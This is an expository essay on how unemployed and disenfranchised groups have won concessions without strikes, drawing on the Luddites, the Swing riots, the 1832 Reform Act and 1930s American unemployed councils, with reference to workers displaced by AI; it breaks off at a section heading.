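# How groups that could not strike won concessions, and what remains for people displaced by AI

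## Bargaining power when there is no labor to withhold

People without jobs cannot strike, but some have still won money, work, legal rights or a delay from governments and companies. American cities expanded relief (aid in cash, food, rent or temporary jobs) in the early 1930s while unemployed crowds filled their relief offices. In 1977 disabled protesters occupied a federal building in San Francisco until the government signed rules against discrimination. Unemployed Argentines blocked highways in the 1990s and got unemployment subsidies. Many similar campaigns won nothing. Workers who expect AI to take over their jobs now face a similar problem of how to bargain without labor to withhold.

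Leverage is the ability to make refusing a demand worse for a decision-maker than granting it. The target is the official, agency, legislature or company with the power to grant the demand. A concession is something of value that the target would not otherwise have granted. Labor leverage, which these groups lacked, comes from being able to stop work that an employer or a state needs.

They also fell outside the legal definition of collective bargaining. The Collective Bargaining Convention, in the treaty series of the United Nations (1981), applies the term to negotiations between employers or their organizations and workers' organizations, over matters such as working conditions. A welfare recipient at a county office belongs to neither party. In a broader sense, bargaining includes any group's efforts to extract terms from anyone able to grant them, but it lacks the same legal protections.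 An American employer has a legal duty to negotiate with a recognized union, and the contract they sign binds both. A mayor has no duty to meet with a crowd of unemployed people and can usually withdraw any concessions the following year.

### Why strikes work, and when they fail

A strike works because the employer loses money while the strikers stay out. Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster (2018), in *The Power Resources Approach*, trace workers' bargaining power to two sources. One is their place in production. Where plants depend closely on one another, a stoppage at one causes losses well beyond it. The other is the labor market. Workers can leave if their skills are rare, unemployment is low or they have other income, so the employer will pay to keep them. Employers fight back by moving plants, reorganizing production or installing machinery. Mass unemployment also weakens workers' bargaining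 position in the labor market, even if the employer does nothing.

A strike threatens an employer only to the extent that the strikers are hard to replace. *The Right to Strike*, published by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the main US law on strikes, explains that an employer may not fire people who strike for better pay or conditions but may replace them. If the replacements are permanent, the strikers have no right to their jobs back when the strike ends; the NLRB says elsewhere that they are entitled to recall only when suitable openings occur. Workers who strike against an employer's unfair labor practice have more protection, since the employer may not replace them permanently. A person whose job is already gone cannot threaten to strike.

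In her presidential address in the American Sociological Review (2008), the sociologist Frances Fox Piven argues that people at the bottom of society have power because others depend on their cooperation. She notes that scholars usually derive power from resources such as wealth, status and armed force, which are concentrated at the top. Some scholars add free time to the list, but Piven remarks that the unemployed should then be very influential. In an interview with Global Dialogue, she gives the example of nannies, who can stop the lawyers and accountants who employ them from getting to work by staying home. She calls this withdrawal "in effect a strike". Nobody depends on the unemployed at work any more, so they have to find other settings where people depend on their cooperation.

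### A simple decision rule

As an illustration, suppose a target facing a campaign has three options and picks the one that harms it least. It can concede and take a loss C, which includes what it gives up to meet the demand, the precedent it sets and the supporters it angers. It can endure the campaign and take a loss E, in lost business, staff time, bad publicity and lost votes. Or it can repress the campaign, making protest harder or riskier through police, prosecution, surveillance or loss of benefits, and take a loss R, which includes any backlash. The target concedes only when C is the smallest of the three.

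| Situation (millions of dollars) | C | E | R | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Concede |
| Police can clear the protest with little backlash | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Repress |
| The target expects the protest to fade early | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | Wait |

In the second row, the protesters lose even though they are as disruptive as before and their demand would cost the target no more to meet. In the third row, the outcome depends on how long the target thinks the protesters will last. If the campaign costs the target $100,000 a week, E is $1.5 million over fifteen weeks and $0.6 million over six.

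The rule adapts a model by the political scientist Joseph Luders. In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a book on movements and their targets, Luders (2012) argues that a target's response can largely be predicted from the relative size of two costs a movement imposes on it, the cost of disruption and the cost of conceding. In *Vacillators or Resisters?*, Turner and De Fazio lay out the predictions. A target gives in when disruption costs are high and concession costs are low, and resists when disruption costs are low and concession costs are high. If both are high, it wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression, and if both are low, it goes along with local custom. The illustration splits resistance into waiting and repressing because the two feel very different to protesters. *Dynamics of political protests*, a cross-national study of protests from 1990 to 2014, offers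 some broad support for the basic idea. It found that high concession costs brought coercion and high disruption costs brought accommodation.

Northern Ireland in 1968 shows how a target can misjudge R. On October 5, police in Derry attacked a banned civil rights march with batons in front of an Irish television crew. The footage was shown abroad, the British government put pressure on Northern Ireland's government, and seven weeks later Prime Minister Terence O'Neill offered reforms. They covered the allocation of public housing and created an official to hear complaints, but left out the movement's demand for universal suffrage in local elections. This partial concession also divided the opposition, with moderates calling a truce while a student group planned another march.

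Turner and De Fazio base their main objection to Luders on the same case. William Craig, the minister who had banned the march, kept resisting when the model predicted that he would waver, and he lost his post as a result. They conclude that ideology and emotion belong among the costs. That seems right, but if an analyst can add "hatred of the protesters" to C after seeing the target refuse, the rule will explain nothing because it will fit every outcome. Analysts have to derive the costs from evidence that predates the response.

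### What people without jobs may still control

Losing a job removes one means of raising E. Several others survive, in weakened form:

- Public order. A crowd in a relief office or across a highway stops other people's work. Schmalz and colleagues call the power to interrupt transport "logistical power", and note that people who earn no wage can exercise it through street blockades.
- Votes. These matter when an election is close and the official believes that the group will turn out and vote together.
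- Purchases. A boycott hurts a shop that already depends on the group's custom. The unemployed have little to spend, so they generally need employed sympathizers to join in.
- Legal claims. Where a statute entitles people to a benefit, they can sue for it, or apply all at once. This takes lawyers, whom poor groups often cannot pay.
- Permission to build. Residents can object when a company needs a zoning change, a power line or a water permit.
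- Data. People produce the writing, images and records of work from which companies build AI systems, and may be able to refuse access or demand payment. The threat is weaker against a company that already holds a copy.

Being out of work strengthens only one kind of leverage, the ability to disrupt public order, because people without jobs have time to block a road for long periods. Their other leverage is as voters, customers and residents, which they share with everyone else, so a target can easily discount them unless others join in.

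### Lipsky and the third parties

*Protest as a Political Resource* (1968), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the classic account of how others come to join in. It draws on his studies of protest groups in New York and elsewhere. Lipsky argues that fifteen people sitting in a mayor's office cannot move a city government by bargaining, because they have nothing the mayor wants. But they can put on a display that newspapers and television carry to people whose opinion the mayor does care about, such as voters, churches or civic associations. The mayor then responds to those people, or acts early to head off their reaction. In terms of the rule, third-party support supplies much of E and nearly all of the backlash in R.

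Lipsky distinguishes protest from strikes and some boycotts, where the group already has something to bargain with. Protest in his sense creates a bargaining resource out of other people's reactions. Its leader has to satisfy the group's members, the press, third parties and the target, who all want different things. Angry language may hold the members together and get the leader into the papers, but then keep the leader out of the meetings where officials settle the policy. Tenants who expect eviction stay away from protests, yet outsiders take protesters more seriously when they can see the risk. Lipsky's example is a group of Mississippi parents and young children who made the long bus trip to Washington in 1966 to defend the funding of Head Start, a preschool program. He thought a protest at home might not have earned them the same respect.

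Because the pressure comes from third parties, the target can satisfy them without meeting the protesters' demands. It can hold a ceremony, repair the worst building on the street, plead that it lacks the money or authority, discredit the leaders, or commission a study and wait. New York's housing agencies set up special procedures for cases that reached the press. These helped the tenants concerned but drew staff away from routine work, and no agency could treat every case as an emergency without far more money. In the earlier example, suppose a $0.1 million study calms the newspapers enough to cut E from $1.5 million to $0.4 million. The protesters then get only the study, and the target pays $0.5 million in all, half the cost of conceding.

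Lipsky concluded that powerless groups cannot rely on third parties for long and need stable resources of their own. Piven agrees that they need more than an audience, but she and Richard Cloward argued that the poor win through disruption, which building organizations tends to weaken. If Lipsky is right, a protest that the press ignores should fail however much it disrupts, whereas Piven's account implies that blocking a road should work even on a target that doesn't have to worry about public sympathy for the protesters.

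### Free riders, and why unemployment makes them worse

Either way, people have to take part. Suppose a campaign would bring $500 a year to each of 10,000 poor families, and one more marcher raises its chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. That marcher adds $5,000 a year to the families' combined expected gains, but only 50 cents to his own family's. If marching takes a day and might get him arrested, he does better to stay home and collect the $500 if the others win. Unions have partial remedies for this free-rider problem, such as agreements with the employer that require workers to pay toward the union's costs. An association of the unemployed has no employer to sign such an agreement and no wages to collect from.

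In *Mobilizing the Powerless*, Andrew Richards (2002) compared movements of the unemployed in Britain and the United States between the world wars and showed that they face many other obstacles. Many jobless people are too ashamed to want to be seen as a group. They lose the daily contact of a shared workplace. They also have little money for dues, and both countries' movements were chronically short of funds. Above all, the movements had trouble keeping members. The Labour politician Aneurin Bevan said the movement was trying to organize "circumstances from which men are trying desperately to escape". Members dropped out when they found work, and many Americans moved elsewhere. The Southern Pacific Railroad threw 683,457 people off its trains in 1932 alone.

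Membership rose and fell with unemployment. Britain's main organization of the unemployed had 100,000 members in March 1923, 10,000 three years later, after unemployment had eased, and 100,000 again in February 1933. Even then, it enrolled only about one unemployed person in thirty. Anyone pressed for concessions by such a group therefore has good reason to wait for its membership to fall.

Still, about a million people passed through the British movement over two decades, and on February 3, 1935, some 300,000 demonstrated in South Wales alone against a new law on unemployment benefits. Richards points to several conditions that offset the usual obstacles. The unemployed were concentrated in mining villages and factory towns, where they could see that others were out of work too, and many had learned to organize in their unions. Outsiders, especially Communists, supplied leadership and discipline.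 When layoffs are scattered across many towns and trades, outside help is the only one of these conditions that organizers can count on.

### How to tell whether protest caused a concession

A city that raises relief after a protest march may have been about to do so anyway, even if the march's leaders claim victory. Testing their claim requires checking whether the protest came before the decision, whether similar places without protests also raised relief, and how much rising need or a coming election would have raised it without the protest.

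Biggs and Andrews (2015), in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, carried out an unusually careful version of this check on the sit-ins of 1960, when black students in the American South occupied lunch counters that refused to serve them. They compared 334 cities and counted only sit-ins between February 1 and April 14, before any of those cities had desegregated its counters. Sixty-six cities had a sit-in during that period, and 90 of the 334 had desegregated by the end of 1961. Sit-ins may have happened where segregation was already weak, so Biggs and Andrews controlled for the strength of civil rights organizations, the segregationist vote, black incomes and other local conditions. A sit-in still multiplied the odds of desegregation by about five, which would raise a 20 percent chance to roughly 55 percent. When they compared cities only with others in the same state, the odds were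 still more than four times as high with a sit-in.

The result is evidence against the sceptics' view that protest is too rare or too weak to matter and that parties and public opinion bring about change instead. It also fits the decision rule, since desegregation was much less likely where organized white opposition made conceding expensive. Sit-ins also made desegregation more likely in nearby cities, perhaps because shop owners there gave way before a protest could reach them. Simply comparing cities with and without sit-ins may therefore understate the effect. But the shops were unusually exposed because they stood in busy downtowns and already relied on black customers. Biggs and Andrews expect disruption to achieve less against targets that do not depend on the protesters, and most targets of the unemployed do not depend on them.

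It is harder to tell whether protest won relief than whether it desegregated lunch counters, because hunger drives both protest and relief spending. Richards found that protest by the unemployed rose and fell with the unemployment rate, so a city that spends more on relief during protests may simply have more hungry people. A better test is to compare cities with equally high unemployment by what each spent per unemployed person before and after the protests. The comparison should also account for elections, since a government that had just won on a promise of relief would probably have provided some without any protests.

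Where no such comparison exists, officials' own papers can help. Turner and De Fazio read the minutes of a Downing Street meeting on November 4, 1968, a month after the Derry march. According to the minutes, a British minister, Alice Bacon, told the Northern Irish government that television coverage of the riot had created strong feeling in Britain for "one man – one vote".

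## English machine breakers and rural rioters, 1811–1834

English textile workers and farm laborers were among the first people to fight over work lost to machines. Between 1811 and 1816, bands of textile workers calling themselves Luddites, after a mythical leader named Ned Ludd, smashed machinery in the Midlands and the north. In 1830 and 1831, farm laborers in the south and east burned haystacks and broke threshing machines in the name of another invented leader, Captain Swing. Few of these people could vote, and the Luddites could not legally form a union. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* recounts that Parliament had repealed many of the laws that regulated wages and kept out certain labor-saving machines, and that in 1799 it banned unions and collective bargaining.

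Luddites in the East Midlands, who knitted stockings on hand-operated frames, were fighting wage cuts. Those in Yorkshire were shearmen, skilled workers who trimmed woollen cloth by hand, and they attacked the frames that could replace them. The government used force against both groups. It deployed 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to Spain and Portugal in 1808, according to Eric Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952). Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

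### Collective bargaining by riot

Hobsbawm argued that many machine breakers acted deliberately and had nothing against the machines. They destroyed whatever property's loss would hurt an employer most, in order to raise their pay or stop a cut. He called this "collective bargaining by riot". It suited weavers and knitters, who had trouble striking because they worked in scattered cottages, had no strike fund and could not keep replacements out. Breaking a loom meant that replacements could not use it either. In 1814, Nottingham's town clerk reported that knitters were striking against a firm whose men mostly owned their frames. Other firms rented frames to their workers and so controlled them, and the clerk thought breaking the frames was perhaps the best way to put pressure on those firms.

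Some of these campaigns won. In 1726–27, West Country weavers broke into their masters' houses and cut up the cloth on the looms, and Parliament then approved a collective agreement that gave them most of what they wanted. Northumberland miners burned pithead machinery in the 1740s and got a sizable raise. In 1765, miners smashed machines, set coal on fire and won the right to choose a new employer when their annual contracts ended. The threat of riots also deterred employers. In 1829, a colliery manager told a House of Lords committee that mine owners in the northeast could not cut wages without risking the destruction of the mines.

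Machine breakers were sometimes selective. In Lancashire in 1778–80, they spared spinning jennies with up to 24 spindles and destroyed larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. Griffin argues in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that the protests from 1811 to 1830 also tended to challenge the effects of machinery on labor and society rather than new technology as such.

However, most of the machine breakers who won concessions in Hobsbawm's account still had jobs. A miner who wrecked the winding gear was enforcing a stoppage at a pit that needed his labor, so rioting protected the leverage he already had. Displaced workers were in a much worse position. Hobsbawm observed that employers tended to install machines in good years, when opposition was weaker. By the time a slump came, new workers were running the machines, and the workers they had replaced could destroy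 the machines but no longer bargain over them.

The shearmen did better because they were skilled and well organized and still controlled much of the hiring in their trade. In 1802, Wiltshire shearmen burned the barns, hayricks and kennels of unpopular cloth makers and destroyed their mills. They seem to have delayed mechanization by more than a decade, since petitioners complained in 1816 that machines absent from Trowbridge during the war were now spreading daily. But Hobsbawm collected cases and did not compare towns that rioted with similar towns that stayed quiet, so his examples show that good settlements sometimes followed riots, but not how often the riots caused them.

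### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm laborers had less to bargain with than the shearmen. Many earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant beating grain loose with a hand flail. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold, so a farmer who owned one had little reason to fear a strike by hand threshers. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and peaked in November. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. In the second half of 1830 alone, laborers attacked 514 threshing machines. They also sent farmers threatening letters, demanded money and food, and pressed for higher wages.

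Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also fed the unrest, so it is not obvious how much the machines contributed. Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines. They added machines recorded in farm surveys and matched them all to riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of parishes without a known machine and in 26.1 percent of those with one. That comparison could mislead because farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, and because the advertisements covered only a minority of machines. Advertisements had mentioned a threshing machine in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked them.

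Differences in soil help solve both problems. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with entirely heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none. Farmers' fear of riots could not have affected the soil, and before 1830 parishes with light soil had no more unrest than others. If light-soil parishes had more riots once the machines had spread, the machines are the most likely reason. With this method, the estimated effect of each additional recorded machine is 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in an ordinary regression.

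The larger figure measures riots per recorded machine. If the newspapers and surveys recorded only one machine in nine, the effect of each actual machine falls to about 0.7 riots, which is still large compared with the parish average of 0.3. The method would fail if wheat farming caused unrest in some other way, for example by leaving more men idle in winter. But Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with light and heavy soil had similar shares of farm workers and similar spending on poor relief.

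Laborers with somewhere else to go rioted less. The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns as in remote ones. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers had kept animals. Caprettini and Voth call both findings suggestive, because the soil method does not work well on the smaller samples.

### Farmers gave way and the government did not

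Many of the laborers' immediate targets conceded quickly. Farmers promised higher wages, and a magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that some put their machines out for the crowd to break. Many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines. A farmer lost little by giving up a machine if it barely paid for itself, as Hobsbawm says was common with new machines, and refusing could mean a burned barn.

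The national government had to consider property across the whole country. Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, rebuked the magistrates and insisted that the law protected machines like any other property. Troops put down the riots, and the courts passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 of them and shipped nearly 500 people to penal colonies in Australia.

The laborers soon lost their raises, but the machines came back slowly and in much smaller numbers. Hobsbawm thought this made the wrecking of 1830 the most effective of all. An early version of Caprettini and Voth's study, *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that rioted, but the published abstract omits this finding. Hobsbawm admitted that he could not separate the laborers' influence from employers' own dislike of the machines. Farm labor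 was also cheap in these districts, which gave farmers another reason not to use the machines.

### The riots and the election of 1831

The riots may have had a larger effect on Parliament, although few laborers had demanded anything from it. In November 1830 the Whigs, who favored limited electoral reform, formed a government under Earl Grey. Their reform bill survived a crucial vote in the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. Grey then asked the king for an election, which in effect became a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether nearby riots changed the result.

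Aidt and Franck counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies and compared the count with the share of seats that reformers won. They adjusted for the constituency's result in 1826, its economy, its voting rules and the influence of local patrons. Each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share. That share averaged 42.9 percent in the 1830 election and 56.6 percent in 1831. They estimate that the riots account for 5.2 points of this 13.7-point rise, which they call about half, though it is closer to two-fifths.

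Their other methods give larger effects. When they compared constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none, they found that the riots added about 14 points in the affected places. They also made an estimate based on walking distance from Sevenoaks in Kent, because the riots spread along the roads from there and places farther away had fewer of them. This gives 2.5 points per riot, which implies a gain of 24 points at the average of 9.5 riots per constituency, more than the entire rise. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the evidence that there was one is fairly strong, because the riots did not predict the result in 1830, before most of them had happened, and riots 50 to 75 kilometers away had no clear effect in 1831.

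Aidt and Franck think that voters and patrons feared an alliance between the rioters and radical politicians. Giving the vote to middle-class property owners would satisfy people who might otherwise have led a revolution. Their later study of the March 1831 vote, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found that rural riots had no influence on how MPs voted. Petitions, peaceful meetings and an MP's own prospects under the bill mattered more, and urban riots had some effect. The laborers apparently influenced Parliament only through the people who chose its members, much as Lipsky's protesters influence a mayor through voters, although the English voters acted out of fear rather than the sympathy Lipsky's protesters hoped for.

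### Why rulers might give up power instead of money

Frightened rulers could simply pay the poor to calm down. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain why that may not be enough. Their model has four steps:

1. A rich minority rules. The poor majority can overthrow it, but only in occasional periods of unrest. A revolution destroys part of the country's wealth, and the poor divide the rest.
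2. During unrest, the rich can tax themselves and hand money to the poor. Once the danger passes they have no reason to continue, and the poor know this.
3. If unrest is rare, the poor expect so few payments over the years that they would do better to revolt while they can.
4. The rich can prevent this by extending the vote. The poor majority then sets taxes every year, and the model assumes that the rich cannot take the vote back.

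Suppose a laborer earns £20 a year, the rich can add at most £10 through taxes, and a revolution would give him £27 a year permanently. He values a pound next year at 90 pence today, a pound the year after at 81 pence, and so on. The table gives the present value of each outcome, starting in a year of unrest.

| Outcome for the laborer | Unrest in 1 year out of 10 | Unrest in 8 years out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
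| Payments only in years of unrest | £219 | £282 |
| Revolution | £270 | £270 |
| The vote | £300 | £300 |

When unrest is rare, he gets £30 this year but can expect an average of only £21 a year afterwards. The payments are worth less to him than a revolution, so only the vote will stop him from revolting. When unrest is frequent, he can expect £28 a year, and he accepts the payments. The rich prefer making these payments to granting democracy because they still pay nothing in quiet years.

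In the model, a well-organized poor majority is therefore less likely to get the vote, because the rich have to keep paying the poor anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state without extending the franchise, while Britain and France extended it. The argument also assumes that the poor can sometimes threaten a revolt, which advanced AI might make impossible.

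Britain in 1832 fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model awkwardly. The Reform Act raised the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent. In the towns it gave the vote to householders with property worth at least £10 a year, but the laborers who had rioted got nothing. Acemoglu and Robinson note that in their model a partial extension has no value as a promise unless the poor become the majority of voters, though they add that a version with a middle class could produce gradual reforms. But if the aim in 1832 was to separate the middle class from the laborers, as Aidt and Franck believe, the reform was not a promise to the rioters.

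Scholars also dispute what Grey intended. Acemoglu and Robinson quote him as wanting "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret his statements. The Whig leaders had favored limited reform long before the riots, so fear cannot explain why they wanted it, though it may explain why they won in 1831. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, propose a motive that does not depend on fear, which is that part of the elite wanted politicians to spend on public goods instead of favors to particular groups. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, doubts that rulers usually choose democracy deliberately and gives more weight to their blunders.

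Two of the model's assumptions matter especially for people without jobs. The first is that any revolution the poor attempt will succeed, whereas troops defeated the Swing rioters within months. The second is that the victors can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who stayed home, which removes the free-rider problem. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) also published a correction to the mathematics under the original title, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) identifies the faulty part as the proposition on when the rich pay and when they extend the vote.

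Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also led to reforms elsewhere in Europe and in Africa.

### The Poor Law of 1834

The reformed Parliament soon made life harder for the laborers. A royal commission on poor relief blamed the Swing riots on low wages and unemployment in 300 of 410 cases, and on agitators or beer shops in the rest. Parliament still passed a new Poor Law in 1834 that aimed to end relief outside the workhouse for able-bodied people, which many farm laborers had depended on in winter. Aidt and Franck list the law among the reforms that favored the existing oligarchy. The law is hard to reconcile with a theory in which reform commits the rich to helping the poor, at least until later reforms gave working people the vote.

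The laborers' strongest claim to a lasting gain is that threshing machines returned slowly, which preserved some winter work, though the riots were not the only cause. Hundreds of families lost someone to the gallows or the penal colonies. People who gained the vote in 1832 benefited more from the riots than the rioters did, despite having risked much less.

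## The unemployed councils and local relief, 1930–1933

Much like England's Poor Law of 1834, American relief in 1929 was meager and given in a form meant to frighten working people away from asking for it. *The unemployed workers' movement* (Piven and Cloward, 2009), a chapter from their 1977 book on poor people's movements, describes a system whose main legal provision for destitute people was the almshouse or workhouse. Some places still handed paupers to whoever would keep them for the least money, and fourteen state constitutions denied paupers the vote. Philadelphia had abolished public relief in 1879, and New York City's charter of 1898 prohibited it outside institutions. Private charities supplied most of the remaining relief, mainly to widows, orphans and people too old or disabled to work.

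Everyone else had to find work at whatever wage employers offered, and most of the unemployed accepted this. Of the families who applied for relief in the San Francisco area in 1932, nearly two-thirds had waited at least a year after the main earner lost a regular job. But the jobless had rebelled in earlier slumps, and relief offices had proved vulnerable to pressure. During the depression that began in 1873, unemployed workers in Chicago swamped a large charity with applications, and it gave relief to about 10,000 people over the next year.

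### How Communists formed the councils

The American Communist Party had only 7,500 members at the start of the 1930s, but it had prepared for a slump. Roy Rosenzweig's *Organizing the Unemployed* (1976) explains that the Communist International in Moscow proclaimed a new period of capitalist crisis in the summer of 1929. That August, two months before the stock market crashed, American Communists founded a labor federation, partly to set up councils of unemployed workers. Organizers looked for recruits at breadlines, cheap lodging houses, factory gates and relief offices.

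On March 6, 1930, the Communist Party held demonstrations in most major cities and claimed that 1.25 million people took part, a figure nobody can now check. In New York, Communist leaders urged a crowd of 35,000 to march on City Hall, and police beat people in the crowd. The mayor agreed to form a committee to raise money for the unemployed, and the organizers went to jail for six months. In July, 1,320 delegates met in Chicago to found the Unemployed Councils of the USA.

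Party leaders had wanted councils based on factories, but people organized where they lived. Early demonstrations mixed demands for relief with slogans about imperialist war and the defense of Soviet China, which puzzled or frightened many of the unemployed. The leaders recognized the problem, and from the autumn of 1930 the local councils concentrated on relief and rent. They also took up small grievances, demanding brooms for housewives in Seattle and milk for a baby in Detroit.

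The councils had few committed members. Rosenzweig puts the active core of the whole movement, including rival groups led by Socialists and by followers of the minister A. J. Muste, at perhaps 100,000 in 1933, less than 1 percent of the unemployed. Many others came to a demonstration or brought a problem and then stopped coming, as members did in the British and American movements Richards describes. The councils were strongest in poor neighborhoods, including black ones, where unemployment and evictions were worst. Katz, in *The Chicago Unemployed Movement's Protests for Food and Housing*, reports an estimate that a quarter of the Chicago councils' activists in 1934 were black, in a city whose population was about 7 percent black.

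### Putting evicted families back in their homes

In Chicago, jobless men came to the councils' halls to rest and talk. When someone ran in with news of an eviction, the men set off for the address and gathered neighbors on the way. The crowd carried the family's furniture back indoors and went home. Police could not prevent these marches because the men did not know in advance where they would go next.

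A manual that the Unemployed Councils (1932) drafted for organizers describes other methods. A crowd could occupy the home and keep out the men who came to clear it, or surround the building. If the family could not return, supporters could carry its furniture to city hall or an official's house. Squads also reconnected gas and electricity that utility companies had cut off, and in Chicago they left signs crediting the councils.

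Naison (2013) explains why the tactic often worked in New York. A landlord had to pay a marshal, the officer who carried out the court's order, for each eviction. If the family moved back in, the landlord had to start again. Marshals were overworked, and many marshals and police disliked putting destitute people on the street. Bronx landlords sued one marshal to make him carry out evictions. In some poor neighborhoods, more than 15 percent of apartments were vacant, so a landlord who could not expect to find a paying tenant lost little by letting the old one stay.

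The tactic also largely avoided the free-rider problem, because a handful of organizers could move the furniture as long as the neighbors were sympathetic or at least indifferent. A rent strike, by contrast, needed tenants across a building to risk eviction and stay united while they negotiated. The Communist *Daily Worker* mentioned only seven rent strikes in New York between March 1931 and January 1932.

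Nobody knows how many families kept their homes this way. Piven and Cloward repeat a claim from a union-published labor history that crowds returned 77,000 evicted families to their homes in New York City. This partisan estimate is almost certainly far too high. The same history says that landlords served dispossess notices, the first legal step toward eviction, on 186,000 families in the eight months to June 1932. According to Naison, fewer than 5 percent of such notices ended in eviction, which would be at most about 9,300 evictions in those eight months. At that rate, evicting 77,000 families would have taken more than five years. Naison estimates that organizers moved furniture back hundreds, possibly thousands, of times, and some of these actions only delayed the family's departure.

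Detroit's councils were more feared. The writer Edmund Wilson reported in March 1931 that they had practically stopped evictions there, and that one landlady had called them to ask whether she could evict her tenant yet.

### Occupying the relief office

A relief protest often began with a single household. Katz's account of Chicago and the councils' manual together give the usual sequence:

1. Activists learn that a relief office has turned away someone on their block. They knock on every door, and the neighbors meet to decide what to demand.
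2. A small delegation takes the demand to the office.
3. If the officials refuse, a larger crowd goes. Some of its members may sit down in the office and stay until it pays the case or the police remove them.
4. If the police break up the protest, organizers return with more people. They add the right to assemble to their demands and take them to a higher authority.

Relief officials usually gave way at first. They had few fixed rules and were used to deciding each case as they saw fit, for applicants too ashamed to argue. The discretion that had made it easy to turn these people away made it hard to refuse a crowd. An official who decides personally can't tell protesters to take their complaint to the legislature, as one bound by a regulation can, because the crowd knows he can pay on the spot.

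Relief offices also lost less by giving in than by refusing. A concession meant a food basket or a month's rent, while a refusal could stop the office from serving anyone else that day. Social workers in Chicago often hesitated to call the police because they knew how badly the families needed help. In the decision rule, C was small, and both E and R were large.

The Unemployed Councils expected small demands to lead to larger concessions. According to their manual, if a council disputed the contents of every food basket, officials would soon find it easier to grant cash. By 1932 the Chicago councils had handled several thousand individual cases. Rosenzweig considers this casework more important than the occasional increase in a city's relief budget, and it also attracted most members.

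But each success also encouraged the next protest. Chicago had 408 demonstrations in 1931 and 566 in 1932, so giving in to one crowd no longer did much to prevent further protests. In January 1933, after repeated clashes, the county welfare bureau barred delegations from local relief stations and told them to take complaints to a separate office. The unemployed groups boycotted the new office, but the bureau held firm and the groups gave in. They lost members as a result. Where officials kept meeting delegations, pressure continued to win concessions. In a study completed in 1937, observers spent thirty days at five New York relief offices and recorded 196 demands by unemployed groups, of which officials granted 107.

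### What crowds won from city governments

Larger crowds tried to change city budgets. In October 1930, unemployed New Yorkers rallied at City Hall to demand $25 a week for each person out of work. Police attacked them and injured two organizers, but the Board of Estimate, which controlled the city's budget, appropriated $1 million for relief. That was enough to pay 40,000 people $25 each for one week.

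In August 1931, Chicago police killed three black people who were resisting an eviction, and three policemen were injured. Mayor Anton Cermak promptly ordered a moratorium on evictions. One official later recalled telling leading businessmen on Saturday that the only way to restore calm was to put the evicted men to work. They said they had no money, but they found some by Monday, and 300 men started work in the city's parks. If the official remembered correctly, fear of another riot led to those jobs.

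The moratorium gave tenants only a short reprieve. Katz cites a count of 63,152 evictions in Chicago in 1932. The number fell to 8,876 in 1934, a drop he attributes to higher relief payments. Crowds could delay an eviction, but most families needed rent money to stay in their homes.

In June 1932, Atlanta's city and county authorities decided to drop 23,000 families from relief, saying they had run out of money. About a thousand unemployed people rallied at the courthouse, and the authorities reversed the decision and found more money. Piven and Cloward take this account from the memoir of Angelo Herndon, a Communist who helped organize the rally and had reason to credit the rally with the reversal. Georgia convicted Herndon of inciting insurrection for his part and sentenced him to twenty years in prison. The US Supreme Court did not overturn the sentence until 1937.

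Chicago's reversal later that year is better documented, but its cause is less clear. On October 1, Cermak announced that the city would halve relief payments because the money had run out. On October 31, the councils and the Socialist-led Chicago Workers' Committee on Unemployment marched through the city together. Piven and Cloward put the crowd at about 25,000 (other estimates range from 10,000 to 50,000) and write that the authorities then quickly borrowed money from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, and canceled the cut. In Katz's account, however, a state relief official secured the $6.3 million loan after the groups had announced the march but before it took place, and Cermak withdrew the cut shortly afterwards.

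The march therefore could not have produced the loan, though the threat of it might have. Katz argues that quick reversals come close to a controlled experiment, since few other events can explain why officials changed their minds. That reasoning is weaker here because a month passed between the announcement of the cut and the march. Officials were short of money throughout that month, which gave them a strong reason to seek a loan with or without the march, and a national election was due on November 8.

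Chicago's groups also applied pressure without mass marches. When the state relief commission announced in May 1932 that it would close its offices in the county, the Workers' Committee lobbied newspapers, spoke on the radio and asked the city's richest bankers to lend the county money. The day before the planned closure, the bankers lent enough to keep the offices open for two months. Katz is unsure whether the committee's efforts were decisive.

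### Piven and Cloward's thesis about insecure leaders

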